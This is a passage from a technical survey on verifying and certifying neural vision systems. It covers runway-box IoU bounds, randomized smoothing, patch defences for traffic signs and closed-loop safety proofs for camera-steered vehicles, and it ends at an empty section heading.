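Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) try to prove that the IoU stays above a threshold, usually 0.5, for every image in the perturbation set. A standard verifier first computes an interval for each of the box's four coordinates. The remaining task is to find the lowest IoU these intervals allow.

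Ordinary interval arithmetic does this badly. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 and each predicted edge may be off by 1 in either direction. The predicted box then has an area between 64 and 144, and the shared area is between 64 and 100. Combining the worst of each gives a lower limit of

64 / (100 + 144 − 64) ≈ 0.36

which is below 0.5. But this calculation uses the largest possible box together with the smallest possible overlap, and the largest box contains the whole true box.

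Cohen and colleagues showed that the IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur when every edge is at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 combinations to check. In this example, the lowest IoU is 0.64, for the 8 × 8 box inside the true one, so the property holds.

The method was tested on a small network that outputs one runway box, using 40 synthetic images of approaches to one airport in Iceland. The images came from LARD, a public dataset for detecting runways during landing. The table gives the share of boxes proved stable using coordinate intervals from CROWN.

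| Change | Largest amount | Interval arithmetic | Exact lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact calculation helps a great deal and takes negligible extra time, but the amounts of noise and brightness are very small. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and brightness of 0.004 is about one step.

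### From the runway box to the aircraft's position

In the landing system that Cohen and colleagues had in mind, one network first finds a box around the runway. The system then crops the image around that box, and a second network finds the runway's four corners, from which software can compute the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). Kouvaros and colleagues had verified networks for this second task in 2023. These were segmentation networks, which label each pixel instead of the whole image.

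Cohen and colleagues compared how much change each stage could tolerate while every test case could still be proved. For noise, the limit was 0.0002 for the runway box and 0.00000001 for the corners. They suggested using the smaller limit for the whole system, but called this combination naive. It would not verify the complete pipeline, because a small movement of the box changes the crop, which alters the second network's input far more than the noise does.

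Detectors of practical size have so far been given statistical guarantees instead. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) enlarges runway boxes by a margin chosen from calibration images, and *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies a related method to the detector YOLOv11n. Such methods are designed to include the true object in a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%, if the new cases resemble the calibration data. Unlike a proof around one labelled image, they can cover new scenes, but they don't guarantee the result for any particular image.

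Even with a perfect verifier, engineers would still have to make some decisions. Cohen and colleagues ask from what distance a runway detector should be stable, and how much overlap is enough. In their tests, the bounds were weakest when the aircraft was far away and the runway appeared small. The answers belong in the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, but *LARD 2.0* (2026) observes that work on vision-based landing rarely defines this domain in detail.

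### Using one network to define what another must do

Xie and colleagues propose a way to state the stop-sign rule after all. They train a separate network g to recognize stop signs, and use it in the specification of the driving network f:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They call this a neuro-symbolic specification because it combines logic with a neural network. The verifier analyses the two networks together, searching for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate". If no such image exists, the rule holds for all possible images, including scenes nobody has photographed or labelled.

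Xie and colleagues had to modify the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows this as standard. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 main track had a version in the new language.

A second kind of specification network, an autoencoder, can restrict a proof to realistic images. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input and tends to do this poorly for images unlike its training data, so the specification can apply only to images that it reproduces closely. When Xie and colleagues verified digit classifiers without this restriction, many of the counterexamples looked like random noise. Adding the restriction produced counterexamples that looked much more like digits.

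The experiments were very small. For traffic signs, f had 36 hidden neurons, g had 15, and the images were 16 × 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues checked whether f gives the same answer as g whenever g recognizes a certain sign. They proved that it does for all ten signs they tried, in five repetitions with different networks. On MNIST, every completed check of the same property found a counterexample.

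They suggest that the low resolution explains the success with traffic signs. It could also be because some of the specification networks rarely output "yes". If g never outputs "yes", the property is true for every f, including one that never brakes. Such a proof therefore needs separate evidence that g recognizes real signs.

The main objection is that g can be wrong, and the verifier has no way to notice:

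| Image | Output of g | Output of f | Does the specification hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible stop sign | yes | decelerate | yes |
| Stop sign partly covered by snow | no | accelerate | yes, although f makes a dangerous mistake |
| Red advertisement without a sign | yes | accelerate | no, although f is right |

The snow case is the most worrying, because networks trained on similar data are likely to miss the same signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. Every manufacturer would then have to meet the same definition of a stop sign, but a mistake in the reference network would affect all of their proofs.

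## Statistical certificates for large vision models

Bound propagation has to compute bounds through every layer of a network, so it scales poorly to the large models that classify full-size photographs. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that this kind of vote is robust, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that can be certified from the votes.

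### Voting over noisy copies

Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates them:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common class A.
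2. Classify n new copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often A comes up.
3. From the count, compute p_A, a lower limit on the true probability of A that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p_A is above ½, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula in step 4 is a special case of the theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved. If f gives class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns A for every image closer to x than

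R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives step 4.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it assigns A to a share p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case, f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the shift pushes the cloud straight across it. The shifted cloud then gets the answer A with probability

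Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above ½ exactly when the length ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since such an f could exist, no proof based on the votes alone can certify a larger radius. The theorem holds for f of any size or design. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle text as well as images.

### What the confidence level covers

The usual setting is α = 0.001, which means there is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample makes the algorithm return a class and radius for which g is not robust. α does not limit the chance that class A is the wrong label.

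The guarantee also applies to g, which a running system can only estimate by voting again. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use a smaller vote that abstains when the result is close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker inside the certified radius can't change g's answer, but may be able to make the vote close enough that the system abstains.

The 0.1% risk applies to each image separately. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so certifying all of them could yield up to 108 false certificates an hour on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates for very large networks, calls even this error rate unsuitable for security-critical uses. It also objects that lowering the rate takes many more samples, which seems overstated. If all 10,000 copies agree, lowering α a thousandfold, from 0.001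 to 0.000001, reduces the certified radius only from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, or about 6%.

### From Euclidean distance to pixels

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Within this radius, an attacker could change a single value across its whole range or change every value slightly. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by ε moves the image a distance of ε√150,528, or about 388ε. The guarantee therefore covers a change to every value of only 1.16/388, about 0.003 or 0.8/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image.

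Other kinds of noise don't remove this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a large class of noise distributions, the per-pixel radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed per-pixel radius for every classifier must grow in proportion to √d on nearly all pixels. For a radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image, with p_A at 0.99, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 5.2, five times the full pixel range.

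Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging 16 neighbouring pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image four times as wide and four times as high can tolerate about four times the σ. The Euclidean radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the per-pixel guarantee stays the same. But in practice, researchers use a σ between 0.25 and 1 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A given Euclidean radius allows only a seventh as much change per pixel on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

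### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one makes many mistakes on noisy images, which lowers p_A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a specially trained denoising network in front of it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Dvijotham, the first author of the PVT paper, was one of the group. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many steps, and its training covers noisy images of the form

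x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t is a constant for step t (unrelated to the confidence level α). To match noise of strength σ, one finds the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, this gives α_t = 0.8. One then multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, removes all the noise in a single step and classifies the result. Running the remaining steps gave worse accuracy, probably because each of them adds fresh noise and can destroy information about the original.

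The certificate is valid whatever the denoiser does, because the theorem treats the denoiser and classifier together as f. But the denoiser can turn a noisy image into a clean picture of something else, which reduces the votes for the correct class. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that would confuse the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several Euclidean radii, using the best noise level for each.

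| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

With only 100 test images, the figures in the last row could easily be off by five points, so the lead at radius 0.5 may be chance. The lead at 1.5 is too large for that, although *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reached 53.0% at this radius.

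These results make smoothing competitive for small per-pixel changes too. On a 224 × 224 image, a Euclidean radius of 1.5 covers a change of almost 1/255 to every value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their images at that radius, while the best deterministic training method certified about 14% of downsized ImageNet photographs at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel radius of 2/255 fits inside a Euclidean radius of 0.44. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at 0.5, about as many as the best deterministic methods at 2/255. Their classifier was also far more accurate on unaltered images, but they started from one trained on millions of other images.

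Smoothing certifies far fewer CIFAR-10 images than deterministic methods do when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. Covering all such changes takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified about 9% of the images at a radius of 1.75, compared with 35% to 40% for deterministic methods at 8/255.

Another problem is that no single σ suits all radii. More noise allows a larger radius but reduces accuracy. At a σ of 0.5, the certified radius can't exceed 1.60 even if all 10,000 copies agree, and using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to 1.91. Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore trained a second network to choose σ for each image. The theorem would no longer apply if an attack could change that choice, so they smoothed the second network as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and the two error probabilities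 add up.

On ImageNet, this method certified 48.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 41.0% for an earlier method that also adapts the noise. But an ordinary diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 52.4%, and one with σ fixed at 1.0 did better at radius 2.0. Choosing the noise for each image is therefore a compromise, useful mainly when one model has to handle a range of radii.

Many papers summarize their results as an average certified radius, which can mislead. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. It also reports the best average on CIFAR-10, achieved with a training method that discards hard images.

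### Time per image

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 3,300 pictures in that time, and newer hardware is not thousands of times faster. Even a vote with 100 copies, which gives an answer but no radius, took 0.15 seconds, or four and a half frames.

Diffusion denoisers add to the certification time. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify at a batch size of 32 on an A100, a data-centre chip. Even if this is the time for the whole batch, 10,000 copies take nearly eight minutes. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, measured 52 minutes per image for another diffusion method. They trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. Certification with this network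 still needs thousands of passes per image, but it reduced computation 85-fold on average compared with diffusion methods and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 5.3%.

For now, engineers could certify a set of test images in advance and use only the smaller vote while driving. This would show how often the model is robust on the test images, but would give no radius for each new camera image.

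In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid sampling the network repeatedly by calculating from a single pass how the noise affects the scores. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They say the formal guarantee still holds, but the calculation treats most of the network as linear around the image, and the samples they then draw come from this approximation. An error in the approximation could make the radius too large, and drawing more samples would not reveal it.

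*RRISE* (2026) trains a network to estimate the radius, spreading the computation over many images as PVT did. Unlike a bad multiplier in PVT, an overestimated radius gives a false guarantee unless something else corrects it.

### Detectors and segmentation

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence for object detectors against attacks of limited Euclidean size. A detector outputs coordinates, which can't be put to a majority vote, so the method takes their median over the noisy copies. It uses the median rather than the average because a few extreme values can move an average a long way. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining.

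The limits on the median follow from the same shifted-cloud argument. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the attack has length 0.25, so it shifts the cloud by one standard deviation. If a box's left edge is at or below pixel 108 in 84% of the copies of the original image, it must also be there in at least half of the attacked copies, so the median can't exceed 108. Similarly, the median can't fall below the 16th percentile of the left edge across the original copies. Apart from sampling error, this gives an interval for each edge of the box.

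Segmentation needs a separate vote for each pixel. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a 0.1% risk for each could produce about 50 false certificates per image. Dividing the permitted risk among the pixels solves this but shortens the certified radii. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) replaces independent pixel noise with random but meaningful changes to the picture. On photographs of faces, this method segmented most parts of the face much better than ordinary smoothing when the noise was strong. Its radii measure a different kind of change, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean radii.

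### Stickers on signs

A sticker changes only a small area of the sign, but can change it completely. Turning a 20 × 20 patch from black to white changes 1,200 colour values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of about 35, while the largest radius in the ImageNet table is 3. Patch defences therefore assume a limit on the size of the altered area and allow any change inside it.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, hides parts of the image with square masks and works with any classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. For images of 32 × 32 pixels and a 5 × 5 patch, they used 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed five pixels apart in a 6 × 6 grid. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. In one direction, for example,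 a patch on pixels 7 to 11 lies inside the mask on pixels 5 to 13. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, note the majority answer. Take each mask that gave a different answer and combine it with every mask in the set. If the answer stays the same every time, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

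To certify an image, one checks that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks, a total of 666 cases including the 36 with a single mask. If all are correct, no patch of the permitted size can change the defence's answer.

To see why, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The attacked and unaltered images are identical under M, so the answer with M is correct, and it stays correct with any second mask. If all 36 answers agree in step 1, they are correct because M's answer is one of them. If the majority is wrong, M's answer differs from it and passes the test in step 2. A wrong answer can't pass, because adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority is right, no other answer passes and step 3 returns the majority. The argument involves no sampling, so the guarantee is exact rather than statistical.

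Getting all 666 answers right is difficult because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With a normally trained small network, masks at the border caused error rates of about 3%, but the four central masks caused error rates of 50% to 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. The patch covered 2.4% of the image in every test, and all the figures below are with the defence in place.

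| Classifier | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 32 × 32 images | Normal | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| | With masks | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, 128 × 128 images | Normal | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| | With masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The attacks targeted the undefended classifier, so an attack designed for the defended one might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified figure. Each result comes from one training run and 2,000 test images, and all the patches were digital.

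The permitted patch is also fairly small. If a sign 60 centimetres wide filled the picture, the patch would be about 9 centimetres across. The proof covers only one such patch. Tests on ImageNet use similar sizes. *CertMask* (2025), another masking defence, considers square patches of 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels.

Each image needs between 36 and 666 passes through the classifier, or about 1,100 to 20,000 per second for a camera running at 30 frames per second. That is a lot of computation, but far less than smoothing requires. PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the unaltered image and its correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this with what it describes as the first masking defence that can certify, after deployment, that it has recovered the correct label from an image that already contains a patch.

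## Proving the safety of a system that steers by camera

The guarantees so far concern single images. A car or an aircraft takes thousands of images, and acting on one changes what the camera records next. The perception component, the controller and the vehicle therefore form a closed loop. Safety, such as the aircraft staying on the runway or the car stopping before it hits an obstacle, is a property of the whole loop.

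### Which errors matter

A one-line model of lane keeping shows how loosely safety depends on the accuracy of each output. Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. The camera system reports x + e, where e is its error, and the controller moves the car back by half the reported distance. Wind and bumps add a disturbance w of at most 0.2 m in either direction:

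new x = x − 0.5(x + e) + w

The car must stay within 0.8 m of the centre. If it is there now, its next distance from the centre is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5|e| + 0.2, or 0.6 + 0.5|e|. This is at most 0.8 m if the error |e| is at most 0.4 m. The same argument applies at every later step, so a car that starts within 0.8 m of the centre stays there as long as the error never exceeds 0.4 m.

The system can therefore be safe even if the estimates are wrong in every frame. Correct estimates also don't guarantee safety. If the controller moved the car back by 2.5 times the reported distance, a perfect estimate at x = 0.8 would send the car to −1.2, even without wind. A label can also be correct but omit what the controller needs, as when a detector labels the vehicle ahead "car" in every frame but places it ten metres too far away.

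Errors also affect later images. Suppose the car is 0.8 m from the centre and a single estimate is 1 m too low. The controller then steers the wrong way, and the car ends up between 0.7 and 1.1 m from the centre. The next image comes from a position that may be rare in the training data, where the next error may be larger. Average accuracy on a fixed set of test images doesn't measure this effect.

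### Perception contracts

The limit of 0.4 m is a specification for the perception component, and it comes from what the controller can tolerate. A perception contract generalizes this idea. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions on a region R of safe states:

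- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the real estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state in R, every estimate in M(x) leads to an action that keeps the system in R.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness without analysing images, because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance involves the camera, the weather and the neural network.

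For the lane example, M(x) could contain all estimates within 0.4 m of the truth, but a wider contract is also correct. The car stays within 0.8 m for every disturbance if the estimate lies between 2x − 1.2 and 2x + 1.2:

| True offset | Allowed estimates | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.2 to 1.2 m | −1.2 to 1.2 m |
| 0.4 m | −0.4 to 2.0 m | −0.8 to 1.6 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.4 to 2.8 m | −0.4 to 2.0 m |

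In the middle of the lane, the position estimate can be off by more than a metre without causing harm. At the right-hand limit, it can safely be 2 m too high but only 0.4 m too low, because a low estimate makes the controller steer back too little.

Researchers have used perception contracts to analyse lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. According to Miao and colleagues, the lane-keeping researchers fitted the contract to data and proved correctness by program analysis. They tested conformance to the contract but did not prove it, because the perception software and its dependence on the environment were too complex.

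Passing such tests does not rule out frequent violations. If 1,000 independent test images all satisfy the contract, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar images violate it. At 20 frames per second, that still allows three or four violations a minute.

Many papers prove guarantees without stating what they require of the sensors. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. They describe assumptions as connecting proofs about a model to facts about the real system. Safety was the most common guarantee, but only 8.5% of the tags they gave to assumptions concerned sensing or perception. They infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted.

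### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Proving conformance would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could take in a given state. As with stop signs, nobody knows how to write one for real roads.

Closed-loop verifiers are also designed for far fewer inputs than an image has. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition for these tools. Every controller received a short list of numbers, such as speeds, distances and angles, and none received camera images.

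Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University avoided both problems in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* by replacing the camera with an image generator. The generator takes the vehicle's state and two latent variables and outputs an image. The generator and the perception network together form one network with only four inputs. Generators can also define perturbation sets for single images, but here the vehicle's state changes at every step.

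The test case is a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing takes a picture, which software reduces to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. A neural network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway.

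The proof has four steps:

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, use a neural network verifier to bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.
3. Compute a box that contains all possible next states, and list every cell that the box touches.
4. Trace these lists backwards from the cells off the runway to find every cell that might lead there. The remaining cells are safe.

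Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. By tracing forward the states the aircraft could reach, they also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The network's estimates were noisy throughout, so the result doesn't depend on accurate perception.

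These proofs are about a loop that contains the generator, so they cover only images the generator can produce. To check how well those images represent the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could output. They found that one generator had learned only the gaps between the centreline dashes. However, the check can't detect conditions missing from the training data, such as other weather or times of day. A short distance also doesn't prove that the network will respond similarly to both images, because of adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image greatly changes the network's output.

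### How slack builds up over many steps

A closed-loop verifier has to compute bounds again at every step, so small overestimates accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the overestimation in the taxiing proof to two causes.

One cause, which also weakens interval bounds, is that the analysis ignores how one quantity depends on another. In the lane example without errors or wind, steering reduces offsets between 0 and 0.8 m to offsets between 0 and 0.4 m. A verifier that bounds the steering separately finds a correction between −0.4 and 0 m. Adding this to the original range gives −0.4 to 0.8 m, which is too wide because it allows pairs of offset and correction that never occur together. Cai and colleagues preserved the dependence by analysing the networks and the vehicle's motion as one function.

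The other cause is rounding to whole cells. Cai and colleagues also studied an emergency-braking system, with cells 0.6 m long and a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers only 1.5 cm in that time. But if the range of possible positions touches the next cell, the verifier must expand the range to include that whole cell. After enough steps, the range reaches the obstacle.

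When Cai and colleagues analyzed a system with a convolutional perception network one step at a time, they could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe, not even those where the car was almost stationary and far from the obstacle. They therefore chained several steps into one large network and rounded only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe by chaining two steps and 2,669 by chaining three. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

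A slower controller was easier to verify. When it acted 10 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although simulations showed slightly more unsafe cells. Rounding matters less at the slower rate because the car moves further between two roundings. On the taxiing problem, removing both kinds of slack shrank the region where the aircraft provably ends up from 661 cells to 240.

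### World models with physical inputs

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) settled every cell of this braking problem. Its procedure first simulates many runs from each cell to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, it bounds the states the car could reach, splitting cells where the bounds are too loose. If a cell is still unsettled, it works backwards from the collision. The cell is safe if, at some intermediate step, the states the car could be in don't overlap with the states that could lead to a collision. More than half of the safe cells needed this backward analysis.

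| Source of images | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. Under full braking, the simulated car decelerates at about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. From about 32% of the starting states in the grid, no controller could stop the car in time.

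The last row uses a new kind of image source, a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what an environment looks like. Akinwande and colleagues trained one that takes the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, and outputs an image. A proof over a range of these quantities therefore covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. The latent variables of the older generators don't correspond to physical quantities, so nobody can tell which weather a proof covers. The colour world model is also smaller than the generator it replaces, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million, and reproduces unseen simulator images better. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, it scored 0.823 and the generator 0.489.

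The complete result is less impressive because it is for the grey generator, which scored only 0.449. It gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. The result for the colour world model is more informative, although Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 undecided cells.

They also had to replace the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention layers, with a simpler convolutional one. An attention network of the original size had an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network. But in about ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved only 10 cells safe with the attention network, compared with 120 with the convolutional one. As with certified training, the more accurate network was harder to verify. All the images came from a simulator, and no proof connects either image source to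 a real camera.

### Deriving the image from geometry

For simple scenes, a formula can replace the learned generator. In an ideal camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f · X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 500 and a lane marking is 1.6 m to the right of the lane centre. When the car is centred, the marking ten metres ahead appears 80 pixels from the image centre. If the car moves 0.4 m to the right, this falls to 60 pixels. The contract in the lane example therefore tolerates a 20-pixel error in locating the marking at that distance.

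In 2022, Santa Cruz and Shoukry introduced NNLander-VeriF, a framework for verifying vision-based aircraft landing that uses a geometric formula to model the camera's images. A proof based on such a formula covers every image the formula can produce, and doesn't depend on how well an image generator has learned the scene.

The proof still covers only a model of the camera image, because the formula leaves out skid marks, fog and dirt on the lens. A runway with clear edges is close to the best case for such a formula. Cai and colleagues consider geometric models unsuitable for complex scenes, and Katz and colleagues note that an exact formula from state to image often doesn't exist in the real world.

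### Counting errors instead of bounding them

Other researchers leave out the image and model only how often perception is wrong. They divide the states into a few classes, run the perception network on test images, and record in a confusion matrix how often the network outputs each class for each true class. They combine these frequencies with the vehicle's motion to build a Markov model, in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of an accident within a given number of steps.

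Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) analysed the taxiing problem in this way. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* for a simulated taxiing task with 15 states (five positions × three headings). The method works for perception networks of any size because it only needs their outputs on test images. It gives a probability of failure in the Markov model, not a proof that failure is impossible.

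The model's main weakness is that it draws each error independently. Suppose the network mistakes "right edge" for "centre" in 2% of test images, and the car leaves its lane after three such mistakes in a row. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But if the cause is glare that lasts several seconds, the three mistakes are likely to occur in a row, and the probability is closer to 2%. Proofs with a generator avoid this problem because the latent variables can take any value at each step, including the same bad value every time.

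The frequencies are also uncertain, since they come from a limited number of images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each frequency with a confidence interval. For example, two errors in 100 images give a 95% interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. The model checker then uses the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

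Peper and colleagues also check whether this model still fits when the system moves to a new environment. They collect new data there and compute the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. If that probability is high, the old guarantee holds in the new environment with that confidence.

Peper and colleagues tried this on two simple simulated systems. In the first, an agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with noise. The guaranteed probability of success from the starting point was 69%. In a related test, confidence in the old model ranged from 65% to 78% in an unchanged environment and was 0% in all ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates. But even the mildest of these ten had cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. They excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether the old model should still apply, so it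 is unknown how well the check detects moderate changes. They also reported the median confidence over all states, which may hide a poor fit in the states where an accident would begin.

The second system steers a toy car up a hill using pictures of the scene. The guaranteed probability of success was 99.91%, but only for starting points where the car was already moving fast and was a few steps from the goal. As problems get larger, the models quickly become too slow to check.

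### Correcting estimates during the drive

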